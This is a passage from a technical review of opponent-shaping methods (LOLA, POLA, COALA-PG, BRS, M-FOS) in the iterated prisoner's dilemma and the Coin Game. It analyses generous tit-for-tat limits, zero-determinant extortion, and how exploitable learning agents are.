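Game theorists call this kind of policy generous tit-for-tat. Unlike strict tit-for-tat, it lets two players return to cooperation after a single accidental defection. The usual limit on generosity is 1 − c/b, where c is what a player loses by cooperating and b is what the other player gains. With c = 1 − f/2 and b = f/2, this limit equals 2(f − 1)/f.

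It is also the learning threshold that Wolfe and Plotkin derived, since this agent's reciprocity is 1 − x. So even a naive learner will learn to defect against an agent that forgives too much.

Generous tit-for-tat is a "good strategy", as defined in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin, 2012), if it stays below the limit and opens with cooperation. Two players who use such a strategy both get the cooperative payoff in the long run, and neither can gain by switching. If one switches and pushes the other below the cooperative payoff, the switcher's own payoff falls too.

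Zhao and colleagues' cutoff of 0.65 is higher than the limit whenever f is below about 1.48, as it is in four of the five versions of the game they tested. At f = 1.1, an agent that forgives 60% of defections could count as having found tit-for-tat, even though a co-player would earn 0.33 a round by always defecting against it and only 0.10 by cooperating.

### Do POLA's agents stay within the limit?

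The policies outer POLA learned are less tidy than generous tit-for-tat. The neural networks almost never cooperate after mutual defection, so a co-player can't profit by defecting all the time. They also don't always return to cooperation after retaliating. The last two columns below account for this and give a co-player's undiscounted long-run payoff per round against the average network policy.

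| f | Limit on forgiveness | Networks' forgiveness after CD | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 1.4 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 1.6 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

At f = 1.33, the game used for most comparisons with LOLA, alternating doesn't earn more than cooperating. At f = 1.1 it earns about 70% more. The network loses 0.05 a round against the alternating co-player, while a constant defector would gain 0.275 a round against that same co-player. At f = 1.25 the networks are over the limit, yet alternating still earns slightly less than cooperating. The limit assumes an agent that always returns to cooperating once the co-player does, but after retaliating these networks do so only 87% of the time, so each defection reduces the co-player's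 payoff more than the limit assumes.

Testing against a fixed defector would not have revealed the weakness at f = 1.1. The average network would cooperate with such an opponent for fewer than two rounds in total and then defect permanently, which looks like firm retaliation.

Outer POLA's agents still forgave with probability 0.45 at f = 1.1 when they used an ordinary table instead of a neural network, so neural networks aren't the cause, either. Alternating would again have earned about 0.17. LOLA's agents with a table forgave with probability 0.00, so LOLA learned the safer policy in the harshest version of the game when it used the encoding that suits it.

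All of these figures are averages over both agents in 20 runs, and possibly no single agent plays anything like the average. A mean of 0.49 could come from 40 agents that each forgive about half the time, or from 20 strict tit-for-tat players and 20 agents that forgive everything. Even so, at f = 1.1, more than a third of the agents must be over the limit of 0.18 for the mean to reach 0.49. The result at f = 1.33 is less reassuring than it looks, because the mean could be 0.45 even if nearly nine in ten agents were slightly over 0.5.

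Checking each agent against its possible best responses would be easy. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) uses Press and Dyson's theorem to consider only memory-one co-players, and a best response doesn't need to randomise. Each co-player is then defined by one move for each of five situations. This gives 32 possible co-players, and the return against each has an exact formula. Neither the LOLA paper nor the POLA paper reports this check.

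### Is the Coin Game a good test?

The Coin Game has no such formula, so the evidence there comes from watching how agents behave. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, argue that the game is inadequate for studying how agents respond to each other over time.

The main evidence in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* is a comparison of two methods for training an agent to influence naive learners. Shaper, the paper's own method, uses a recurrent network that keeps its memory from one game to the next while the co-player learns. The Good Shepherd uses a network without memory that sees only the current board. An agent without memory shouldn't be able to punish an earlier defection. Yet in the Coin Game the Good Shepherd averaged 5.44 points per game and Shaper 4.63. The medians in the paper's 2023 version are in the same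 order, at 4.48 and 3.46. In matching pennies, where memory is essential, Shaper won 0.9 points per round and the Good Shepherd 0.0.

Khan and colleagues explain this by noting that the current board can show what happened earlier. Suppose both agents and a coin are on the same square. Either they all started there, which they say happens 0.12% of the time and only at the beginning of a game, or both agents went for the same coin and a new one appeared on their square. In the second case, one of the agents went for the other's coin. An agent can see this without remembering earlier moves.

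This explanation is plausible, but Khan and colleagues didn't test it, for example by removing the positions that reveal a defection. The Good Shepherd may have influenced its co-players in some other way. The comparison does show that an agent can do very well in the Coin Game without memory, so a high score is not evidence that an agent remembers and responds to what its co-player did.

The POLA agents competed for coins when the greedy program went after all of them, but they may have been responding only to the current board, where an agent can see a rival heading for its coin. Erasing the agents' memory during play would show whether they were also responding to the past, and Zhao and colleagues don't report doing so. Khan and colleagues' version of the game also keeps one coin of each colour on the board, while POLA's has a single coin, so an agent may be able to infer more or less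 from POLA's board than from the Good Shepherd's.

Khan and colleagues found another problem when new learners faced agents that already played well. The experienced agents took the coins so quickly that the newcomers got almost no reward to learn from. A newcomer that leaves its rival's coins alone may therefore have learned nothing. Khan and colleagues largely fixed this by showing each agent the board centred on its own position, and they recommend checking that new learners can learn against a competent player. LOLA and POLA agents start learning together, so this problem is less likely to affect the original results. But any best-response test that trains a new agent against a finished one needs this check, since the new agent could fail to exploit its opponent simply because it hasn't learned to play.

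Khan and colleagues use a harder alternative, a game called IPD in the Matrix. Agents see only part of an 8 by 8 grid and collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When one agent hits the other with a beam, they play a round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each agent's mix of tokens sets its probability of cooperating. Memory made a clear difference, with Shaper scoring 22.44 and the Good Shepherd 16.16. But even the Good Shepherd did far better than pairs of naive learners, which scored 5.56.

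Researchers still use the Coin Game, which is one of the five games in the tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. The paper also shows that a high self-play ranking can mean little. The method that ranked first in Coin Game self-play earned about 0.014 points per step, while two agents that ignore colour would average 0.

A better measure for the Coin Game is how often an agent takes its own colour given which coins the two players took last. These frequencies form the same kind of table as a memory-one policy in the IPD. Khan and colleagues recorded them for Shaper. Before either player had taken a coin, Shaper chose its own colour about 15% of the time. This rose to 25% if the co-player had started by taking a coin of the co-player's own colour, so Shaper was more cooperative towards a cooperator, as a reciprocator should be. Even then, it took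 the co-player's coins three times out of four, and it gained 4.63 points per game while the co-player lost 3.35.

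## Is it cooperation, or extortion that balances out?

Shaper was a little friendlier to a cooperator in the Coin Game, but it still took most of the cooperator's coins. An agent can do something similar in the IPD by cooperating just often enough to make cooperation the co-player's best choice, while keeping the larger share of the gains. Game theorists call this extortion. LOLA agents have a motive to extort because each values only its own return, so two LOLA agents might cooperate only because neither manages to extort the other.

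### Tying the two scores together

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a memory-one policy can fix the ratio between the two players' gains, whatever the co-player does. A player's gain is its score minus the score for permanent mutual defection, which is −2 in LOLA's version of the game. The extortion factor χ is the extortioner's gain divided by the co-player's.

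Take a player that cooperates with probability 0.8 after the co-player cooperates and never after the co-player defects. If the co-player cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, this player cooperates in a fraction 0.8y in the long run. Each cooperative move costs the player who makes it one point and brings the other player two, so

extortioner's gain = 2y − 0.8y = 1.2y

co-player's gain = 2(0.8y) − y = 0.6y.

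The extortioner always gains twice as much over mutual defection as its co-player does, so χ is 2. The co-player can increase its gain only by cooperating more, which raises the extortioner's gain by twice as much. If the co-player cooperates in every round, the extortioner scores −0.8 and the co-player −1.4. The co-player does better than under mutual defection but worse than the −1 it would get with a fair partner.

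Press and Dyson's general recipe looks at how much a player's probability of cooperating changes from one round to the next. After CC and CD the player has just cooperated, so the change is its new probability minus 1. After DC and DD it is simply the new probability. In a long game these changes average zero, because nobody's rate of cooperation can rise or fall forever. The extortioner chooses its policy so that after every outcome the change equals

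φ · [(own payoff + 2) − χ · (co-player's payoff + 2)],

where φ is a positive scale factor. The bracket then has to average zero as well, which makes the extortioner's gain χ times the co-player's. For χ = 2, the bracket equals −1, −5, 4 and 0 after CC, CD, DC and DD. With φ = 1/5, the changes are −0.2, −1, 0.8 and 0, and the probabilities of cooperating are 0.8, 0, 0.8 and 0, as in the example. Press and Dyson derived the rule from a determinant that becomes zero under such a policy, so they named these policies zero-determinant strategies.

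The scale φ must be small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1. With LOLA's payoffs, its maximum is 1/(1 + 2χ), which the next table uses.

| Extortion factor χ | Cooperation after the co-player cooperates | Extortioner's best score | Co-player's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.80 | −1.40 |
| 3 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.57 |
| 10 | 0.57 | −0.57 | −1.86 |
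| Approaching infinity | 0.50 | −0.50 | −2.00 |

With χ = 1, the policy is tit-for-tat, which Press calls a limiting case of extortion in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. At the other extreme, the co-player gains nothing by cooperating. The player's reciprocity there is one half, the threshold above which a naive learner gains from cooperating. The extortioners in the table are therefore all the players who never cooperate after a defection and whose reciprocity lies between one half and that of tit-for-tat.

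A naive learner is easy to extort. Press and Dyson had one follow the gradient of its own score against a fixed extortioner with χ = 5, in a version of the game where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1. The learner ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. They repeated this with ten different measures of distance between policies, which amounts to changing the encoding. The extortion worked every time, though they didn't prove that it always must.

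Extortioners do badly with each other, though. If both players use the policy with χ = 2, each cooperates 0.8 times as often as the other, which is possible in the long run only if neither cooperates. An extortioner and a tit-for-tat player also end in mutual defection. So a fixed extortioner would pass two of the four tests for reciprocity, since it stops cooperating with a defector and makes cooperation the best response. It would fail the other two, self-play and cross-play with tit-for-tat.

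### LOLA against a naive learner

In the IPD, Foerster and colleagues also paired a LOLA agent with a naive learner.

| Pair | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

When LOLA plays a naive learner, both do better than two naive learners playing each other, but LOLA gains more. The payoffs imply that the naive learner cooperated in about 63% of rounds and LOLA in about 55%. Foerster and colleagues write in their conclusion that "LOLA is a way to exploit a naive learner".

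The exploitation is mild on average and doesn't match the steady extortion in the table. An extortioner and a fully compliant victim have a combined score of at least −2.5, while LOLA and the naive learner's combined score was −2.82. Foerster and colleagues don't report the policies behind these averages, which could mix successful extortion with fair cooperation and failed runs. LOLA also earns more with another LOLA agent than with a victim.

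The worked example of LOLA's update shows how the unequal split arises. After three update steps, player 1 cooperated with probability 0.62 if player 2 had just cooperated and 0.08 if player 2 had just defected, which was just enough reciprocity to make cooperation worthwhile for player 2. If player 2 then learned to cooperate in every round, player 1 would score −0.62 and player 2 −1.76. LOLA's shaping term gives the co-player an incentive to cooperate, but nothing in the rule favours an equal split.

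### How two extortioners come to cooperate

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, argue that LOLA's cooperation arises from extortion. They began with five-number policies and exact gradients in LOLA's game, with 2 points added to every payoff. Their learning-aware agent tries to increase its own total return over a series of the co-player's learning steps.

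When this agent trained against naive learners with random starting policies, it learned to extort them, even if it started out always defecting. Meulemans and colleagues found that Press and Dyson's formula fit the policies from 64 runs well but fit random policies poorly.

Two trained extortioners then learned against each other, and both became cooperative. In this phase each agent followed the ordinary naive gradient, which leads two random agents to defect. But an extortioner's reciprocity is above one half, so its opponent gains by cooperating. Each extortioner gave the other this incentive, and each responded to it.

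We can trace this in a simple case with Wolfe and Plotkin's equations for players who react only to the last move. Let p be the probability of cooperating after a cooperation and q the probability after a defection. Two copies of the policy with χ = 2 start at p = 0.8 and q = 0. If both follow their naive gradients in very small steps, (1 − p)² + q² stays at 0.04. At first they are stuck in mutual defection and mainly learn to forgive, which raises q. As cooperation becomes more common, p rises faster. They end at p = 1 and q = 0.2, which is generous tit-for-tat, and cooperate in every round. Their reciprocity never drops below about 0.72, so cooperating benefits each player throughout.

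Greedier extortioners can get stuck. If χ is above about 4.6, reciprocity falls to one half along the way and the gradient vanishes. With χ = 7, for example, the two players stop learning when they cooperate in only 24% of rounds. This calculation leaves out discounting and policies that also depend on the player's own last move, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the details of Meulemans and colleagues' experiment. It does suggest that mutual extortion leads to full cooperation only when the extortion is moderate.

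In Meulemans and colleagues' account, selfish agents need two kinds of experience to learn cooperation. Playing against learners teaches them that their behaviour changes what others do later, which moves them from defection to extortion. Playing against other extortioners, who don't give in quickly, moves them from extortion to cooperation.

### Few look-ahead steps or many

LOLA provides both kinds of experience in a single update. Simulating a naive learner teaches the agent to shape, but the simulated learner starts with the policy of the real co-player, which is another LOLA agent. After a step or two of simulation, the simulated learner still plays much like a fellow shaper. After many steps, it has had time to give in, and the agent learns mainly how to extort a co-player that gives in.

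Meulemans and colleagues tested this with LOLA-DiCE and exact gradients, using 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20 look-ahead steps. Pairs cooperated with a few look-ahead steps but earned little with many. The low scores came from both agents trying to extort each other, not from learning to always defect. The researchers found this by freezing a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and letting a new naive learner play against it. The frozen policy extorted the learner into unfair cooperation.

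Meulemans and colleagues improved the results for long look-aheads by adding the naive gradient, taken at the co-player's actual policy. It made up 60% of the mixture with 20 look-ahead steps, but they added none with one or two steps.

The original LOLA rule already contains this remedy, because it combines a naive gradient, which responds to the co-player as it is now, with a shaping term, which responds to how the co-player will learn. Forecasting the co-player's learning more accurately therefore does not always produce more cooperation, which complicates the case for giving agents a longer look-ahead. By the same reasoning, POLA should tend to cooperate when run with only two inner steps, as Zhao and colleagues ran it.

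### Mixed groups

Meulemans and colleagues also trained agents in groups that contained both naive learners and other learning-aware agents, instead of relying on a short look-ahead. Each agent followed a weighted average of its gradients against the two kinds of co-player. Across 32 runs, the learning-aware agents in mixed groups learned to cooperate with each other. In groups without naive learners, they remained in mutual defection.

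In this experiment, a learning-aware agent followed its naive gradient when it faced another learning-aware agent. The unmixed groups were therefore in effect groups of naive learners, which makes their failure less surprising. The mixed groups are more informative because the same naive gradient led to cooperation once the agents had also learned to extort.

Mutual defection is not an equilibrium in a mixed group. Meulemans and colleagues computed the gradient for agents that always defect and found that it raised one of the five probabilities, that of cooperating after DC (the agent defected and its co-player cooperated). An agent that sometimes rewards a co-player's cooperation teaches the naive learners to cooperate more, and it can profit from that later.

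Mutual tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved away from it because a slightly different policy made naive learners give in faster. These agents still cooperated fully with each other.

### Learning to shape from play

The experiments so far let agents differentiate through their co-players' learning. Meulemans and colleagues also developed COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), which needs neither the co-player's policy nor its learning rule. It treats a long series of games as a single game. The naive co-player updates its policy between games. The learning-aware agent has a recurrent network that keeps its memory throughout the series, so it can detect changes in the co-player's behavior.

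The main difficulty is giving each move the right credit. In the IPD experiment, the agent played 16 games of ten rounds in parallel, after which the naive learner updated on all 16 together. The agents repeated this 20 times. A move affects only its own game until the co-player updates, and all 16 games from then on. COALA-PG therefore weights each move by

(1/16) · (later reward in the same game + total reward in all 16 games after the next update)

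and adds up the results for all moves. No second derivatives are needed. M-FOS, the method from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, leaves out the factor of 1/16 for the current game, so it counts immediate reward 16 times too heavily in this setup and the benefit from shaping almost disappears.

When COALA-PG agents played only naive learners, they extorted them and earned much more than M-FOS agents, which defected from the start. The COALA-PG agents kept the learners cooperating early in the series and exploited them towards the end. That timing makes sense for a selfish agent, because the benefit of rewarding a learner comes later, and near the end there is little time left to gain from it.

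In mixed groups, where three quarters of the co-players were naive learners, COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners. They had to infer from a co-player's moves which kind it was. Groups trained with M-FOS ended up defecting, as did COALA-PG groups without naive learners. These results come from five runs per method.

The pattern was similar in CleanUp-lite, a small grid game about a shared resource. Two players earn points by picking apples, which grow more slowly as a river fills with dirt. A player can clean the river, leave the cleaning to the other, or "zap" the other player to freeze it for five steps. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and zap less, but the learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods. Two COALA-PG agents from a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly.

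### Agents that adapt within one game

LOLA and COALA-PG both need a distinction between agents that learn naively and agents that anticipate learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this distinction in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents are recurrent networks that receive the full history of the current game, an IPD of 100 rounds, as input. Such a network can change its behaviour during a game by inferring what kind of co-player it has, even though its weights stay fixed. Weis and colleagues call this in-context learning.

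Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one player with five random probabilities. It did not know which it was facing. The researchers tried two training methods:

- **A2C** is a standard policy-gradient method that treats the co-player as part of the environment.
- **Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI)** trains a network to predict the moves and rewards of a game. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts its choice towards the move with the better predicted result. The network then trains again on the games played this way.

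Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other in experiments with ten random seeds. Neither method involves predicting how the co-player's weights will change.

To find out why, Weis and colleagues built up the process in stages:

1. They trained a PPI agent only against random memory-one players. It learned to identify its co-player and switch to a best response within a single game.
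2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that keeps looking for its best response will give in to a co-player that makes cooperation pay.
3. They let two extortioners from the second stage play each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more during a game, and training on those games then made both agents more cooperative from the start.

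In this account, every agent is both a naive learner and a shaper. It adapts quickly during a game, so others can extort it. Its weights also change slowly between games, so it can learn to extort others.

Weis and colleagues also removed parts of the setup to see what the cooperation depended on. Without the random memory-one players, the agents learned to defect. They also learned to defect when they received the memory-one player's five probabilities at the start of the game, or a signal that the co-player was another learning agent. An agent given this information doesn't need to work out how its co-player plays, so it doesn't learn to adapt during the game.

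These results show that variety and uncertainty about the co-player were both necessary here. They are consistent with the extortion account, but also with other explanations. An agent that knows it faces another learner can treat those games as a separate problem, in which ordinary learners defect anyway. Varied co-players might also teach agents to reciprocate directly, without any extortion. The best evidence that extortion plays a part in the full setup comes from games recorded early in training, in which both kinds of agent tried to extort each other in the early rounds and then cooperated more.

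The third stage was also less reliable with A2C. Two A2C extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later fell back into defection. The PPI extortioner earned only about 0.9 points per round against its victim, less than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 against its victim, apparently by using a complicated strategy that exploited that particular agent's weaknesses.

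Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to matter for large pretrained models, which already adapt in context and train on varied data, but their own agents are small networks playing a single game.

### Is mutual pressure enough?

One view is that reciprocity between selfish agents is never more than mutual pressure. A tit-for-tat player also gets cooperation by punishing defection, and differs from an extortionist only in the share they demand. In the Edge discussion, the game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak point out that if two players each insist on twice the other's gain, both get nothing. In their view, the only norm that doesn't become self-defeating as it spreads through a population is to guarantee others as much as oneself, which leads back to tit-for-tat.

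Extortion may even help a population start cooperating. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes simulations in which new strategies arise by small mutations and replace old ones if they do better. When the researchers blocked strategies close to extortion, average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations almost never reached cooperation. Extortioners do poorly against each other, but they give others a reason to begin to cooperate.

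In the same Edge discussion, Press describes how two informed players could turn this pressure into an agreement. Zero-determinant strategies also let a player fix the co-player's score, whatever the co-player does. With LOLA's payoffs, a player fixes it at exactly −1 by always cooperating after the co-player cooperates and cooperating half the time after the co-player defects. Two players can guarantee each other this score, and if one breaks the agreement, the other can lower that player's score for a while.

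The opposing view is that this kind of cooperation depends on equal power, so it isn't a disposition to cooperate. The clearest evidence is that the same COALA-PG agent cooperates with its equals and extorts weaker learners. Press and Dyson describe this as the difference between players with and without a theory of mind, meaning the ability to see that the other player may change strategy. A player with this ability can refuse an unfair deal in the hope of a better one. With χ = 2, it loses 0.6 points per round by refusing, while the extortioner loses 1.2. A naive learner never refuses, because it follows its own gradient.

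"Equal power" better describes the condition for a fair split than for cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin found that populations reached cooperation only when learning rates were unequal, and proved that equally fast learners cannot recover cooperation after a disturbance. The slow learners changed little while the others adapted to them, much as a naive learner gives in to an extortioner.

How fairly LOLA plays depends heavily on its co-player. In the worked example, suppose that player 1 has reached tit-for-tat and player 2 always cooperates, whatever player 1 does. With η = 1/4, player 1's gradient for cooperating after cooperation is now −1 from the naive part and +1/2 from shaping. The total is negative, so player 1 starts to defect even though player 2 has always cooperated. If player 2 also played tit-for-tat, it would retaliate, so player 1 would lose by defecting and would have no reason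 to start.

The policy and the learning rule should therefore be judged differently. Tit-for-tat meets Zhao and colleagues' definition of reciprocity whatever pressure produced it, while the extortioner with χ = 2 does not, because it defects after one in five of the co-player's cooperative moves. If training stops once two LOLA agents have learned tit-for-tat, either would lead a new naive learner to cooperate on equal terms. A LOLA agent that keeps learning is not committed to equal terms and will take a larger share from a co-player that lets it.

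## Can a determined co-player exploit these agents?

A co-player can try to exploit a LOLA or POLA agent after training, by searching for the policy that earns the most against it, or during training, by choosing moves that influence what the agent learns next. An agent that withstands the first method can still be vulnerable to the second. For example, no co-player can outscore a fixed tit-for-tat player by more than one unanswered defection, but a clever co-player may lead an agent away from tit-for-tat if the agent keeps learning.

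### Is a short look-ahead the weak point?

LOLA simulates one learning step of its co-player, and POLA simulated two in its larger experiments. Aghajohari and colleagues argue that this makes both exploitable by a co-player that optimises for much longer. Each agent learns to make defection unprofitable for a co-player that has taken only one or two learning steps. After thousands of steps, the co-player may have a policy that the agent never faced in training.

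How much the short look-ahead matters depends on the game. Against generous tit-for-tat in the IPD, a co-player's long-run payoff is linear in how often it cooperates, so its first small gradient step already points towards its best response, and looking further ahead adds nothing. LOLA agents with tabular policies learned strict tit-for-tat from a single look-ahead step. In the Coin Game, a defection may be profitable only after the co-player has learned a whole sequence of moves, which one or two gradient steps are unlikely to find.

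Aghajohari and colleagues did not vary the length of POLA's look-ahead, so their experiments don't show that it causes any weakness. Adding steps isn't an easy fix, because each one takes more memory, and Zhao and colleagues found that the number of these inner steps mattered less than the number of outer steps, in which the agent improves its own policy. LOLA agents with 20 look-ahead steps still tried to extort each other in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments.

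### A tree search against POLA

Aghajohari and colleagues tested fully trained Coin Game agents against their tree search, which approximates a best response by simulating continuations of the game. They compared POLA with their own method, Best Response Shaping (BRS), in 50-step games on the 3 by 3 grid. The scores below are in points per step.

| Co-player | POLA's score | BRS's score | Unconditional cooperator's score |
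|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Fixed defector | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.31 |

The tree search earned more against POLA by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating. It cooperated with BRS throughout.

The result for POLA is stronger than the result for BRS. The search found a profitable defection against POLA's agents, which proves that they were exploitable. It found none against BRS agents, but a better search might, so it is less certain that full cooperation is the best response to them. BRS agents had also trained against a network that uses simulated continuations to choose its moves, so the tree search was a more familiar kind of co-player to them than to POLA's agents.

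The comparison covers six POLA training runs and three BRS runs. Aghajohari and colleagues trained their own POLA agents with the public code, and the average of 0.23 is well below Zhao and colleagues' result, which was close to the maximum. Much of the gap comes from two of the six POLA agents, which did not cooperate with themselves and exploited other POLA agents. The other four did cooperate with themselves. If those four had earned the full 0.34 and the other two had earned nothing, the average would be 0.23.

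The tree search and other POLA agents both exploited the four cooperative agents. The tree search didn't outscore the two uncooperative agents, but it still did better against them than it would have by always cooperating.

### Does POLA retaliate harder?

By this test, POLA retaliates harder than BRS. It lost 0.03 points per step to the fixed defector, compared with 0.11 for BRS. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) also reports a loss of 0.03 for POLA, over ten runs.

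Games between POLA and BRS agents give different results. Aghajohari and colleagues counted taking the other player's coin as defection and recorded how often each agent cooperated in four situations.

| Situation | POLA cooperates | BRS cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | 56% | 100% |
| Co-player has just cooperated | 87% | 99% |
| Co-player has just defected | 14% | 26% |
| Agent cooperated and co-player defected | 69% | 16% |

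The last row covers only cases in which a co-player took advantage of a cooperating agent. POLA agents retaliated in only 22 of 72 such cases, while BRS agents did so in 798 of 950. POLA's low figure in the third row therefore comes mostly from rounds in which both players had defected, after which POLA agents seldom went back to cooperating.

Outer POLA's neural networks behaved similarly in the IPD. They often cooperated after a co-player exploited them but almost never after mutual defection. An agent like this does well against a program that always defects, because the two soon settle into mutual defection. It does worse against a co-player that defects occasionally and otherwise cooperates, a strategy that a tree search can discover.

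There are only 72 cases, and some of these defections may have been punishment for an earlier defection by POLA, since BRS agents usually answered a defection with a defection. Cooperating after a deserved punishment is a sensible way to end the retaliation. Aghajohari and colleagues don't separate these cases from unprovoked defections.

### Training against a best responder

BRS replaces the simulated learning steps with a second neural network, the detective. The detective learns to play a best response to whatever agent it faces, and the agent learns to do well against the detective. The agent is like a player who commits to a policy first, knowing that the co-player will then choose its best reply.

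The detective has to respond to the agent's policy, which is itself a large neural network. Feeding in all the weights would be unwieldy, so the detective gathers information by simulation. In each position, it does the following for every move it could make:

1. Make the move, then continue with random moves for four steps while the agent plays its own policy.
2. Repeat this to get 16 samples.
3. Record the average return that the detective would have received.

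The averages show how the agent reacts. If the agent retaliates, taking its coin leads to a lower average. The detective's network takes these averages and the history of the game as input and chooses a move.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained the detective on earlier versions of the agent to make it useful against many policies. They stored the last 512 versions and added a little random noise to the weights. When they removed both the store and the noise, the results were similar but varied more between runs.

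The agent then follows a policy gradient with one extra term. Writing R₁ for the agent's return, aₜ for its moves, bₜ for the detective's moves, and π₁ and π₂ for their policies, the gradient is

average over games of R₁ · Σₜ [∇₁ log π₁(aₜ) + ∇₁ log π₂(bₜ, given π₁)].

A naive learner uses only the part with π₁. The part with π₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy would change the detective's moves. The agent can compute it because the detective's simulations depend on the agent's policy and the DiCE estimator lets the agent differentiate through them. This part has the same role as LOLA's shaping term, but it shapes the detective's finished reply instead of an opponent's learning step.

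In the IPD, Aghajohari and colleagues replaced the network with an exhaustive tree search. They shortened the game to six rounds without discounting, and the search tried every sequence of its own moves against the agent's sampled replies. The agent's gradient includes its moves in every branch, even those the search rejected. Two cooperating players never see each other retaliate, but the search evaluates defection and rejects it because the agent would retaliate, which gives the agent a reason to keep the threat. Over ten runs, BRS agents with neural network policies learned tit-for-tat.

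### How much of the cooperation comes from the self-play term?

BRS also trains the agent against a copy of itself. The two copies share weights, so every change in the agent's policy changes the co-player's policy too. LOLA and POLA agents also train in pairs, but each updates only its own weights.

Sharing weights can reverse the incentive to cooperate. Suppose both copies ignore history and cooperate with probability p. With LOLA's payoffs, each scores 2p − p − 2 = p − 2 per round, so the slope in p is +1. For a naive learner, which changes only its own probability, the slope is −1. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in symmetric games, where both players face the same situation, the self-play term is equivalent to sharing rewards. Copies expect equal returns, so raising one copy's return through the shared weights is the same as raising the sum of both. In a purely competitive game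 the rewards add up to zero, so the term has no effect.

When Aghajohari and colleagues removed the self-play term, agents in the six-round IPD copied the co-player's last move but opened with defection. This is because opening with defection scores one point more than tit-for-tat against a co-player that plays its best reply. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the last, which gives the tit-for-tat player −8 in total. If the agent opens with defection instead, the best reply is the same, and the agent gets −7. But two copies of this agent defect in all six rounds and score −12 each, while two tit-for-tat players score −6 each.

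Agents without the term learned extortion in a version with an exact formula for the returns, and again in the Coin Game. There they earned a high return against the tree search, which cooperated a lot to get a little cooperation back. They also exploited unconditional cooperators and didn't cooperate with copies of themselves.

So the reciprocity comes from the detective, and the friendly opening and fair split come from the self-play term. Self-play alone could not have produced the result with the tree search, because two unconditional cooperators would score well on the self-play term and a tree search would exploit them. Aghajohari and colleagues did not test this by training agents on the self-play term alone, but the calculation leaves little doubt.

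Part of BRS's training effectively rewards it for its co-player's success, so its 0.33 against itself is not evidence that selfish agents learn to cooperate. POLA agents received no such reward, which affects how we should compare the two methods. The result that does count in BRS's favour is that a selfish search found no profitable way to defect against its agents.

### Steering an agent while it learns

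An attacker that meets its victim during training has more options, since it can behave one way to teach the victim something and another way to exploit what the victim learned. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* treats this as a meta-game with 100 steps. In each step, the attacker chooses a policy and plays it for a complete IPD, and then the victim makes a learning update.

Let x be the attacker's policy and y the victim's. The attacker learns a rule g for choosing its policies, so that

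xₜ₊₁ comes from g(xₜ, yₜ), and yₜ₊₁ comes from the victim's learning rule applied to (xₜ, yₜ),

and it tries to maximise the sum of its returns V₁(xₜ, yₜ) over all 100 steps. The attacker, M-FOS, doesn't need to know the victim's rewards or learning rule. It plays the meta-game many times with different starting policies and keeps whatever works. The researchers trained it in two ways and reported the better result for each victim. One was PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and the other was a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the best.

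The table gives the IPD scores on the usual scale. The cooperation rates follow from the scores and the payoffs.

| Co-player | M-FOS's score | Co-player's score | M-FOS cooperates | Co-player cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | 40% | 95% |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | 36% | 82% |
| Naive learner with a learned starting policy | −0.67 | −1.86 | 54% | 93% |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 | 99% | 99% |

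For comparison, LOLA scored −1.30 in the same experiments against a naive learner, which scored −1.52. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* repeated the naive-learner test with two new runs and found slightly stronger exploitation, with M-FOS scoring about −0.48 and the naive learner −2.17.

The third row shows the difference between the two kinds of attack most clearly. Its co-player learns only a starting policy and then takes naive gradient steps. The starting policy it found was close to tit-for-tat. A fixed tit-for-tat player would have scored the same as M-FOS, apart from one unanswered defection per game. The actual gap was more than a point per round because the victim kept learning.

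### How a learner ends up below mutual defection

Both the naive learner and LOLA did worse against M-FOS than if they had always defected, which would have guaranteed at least −2. A fixed extortioner can't push a co-player below −2 for long, because the co-player would learn to defect.

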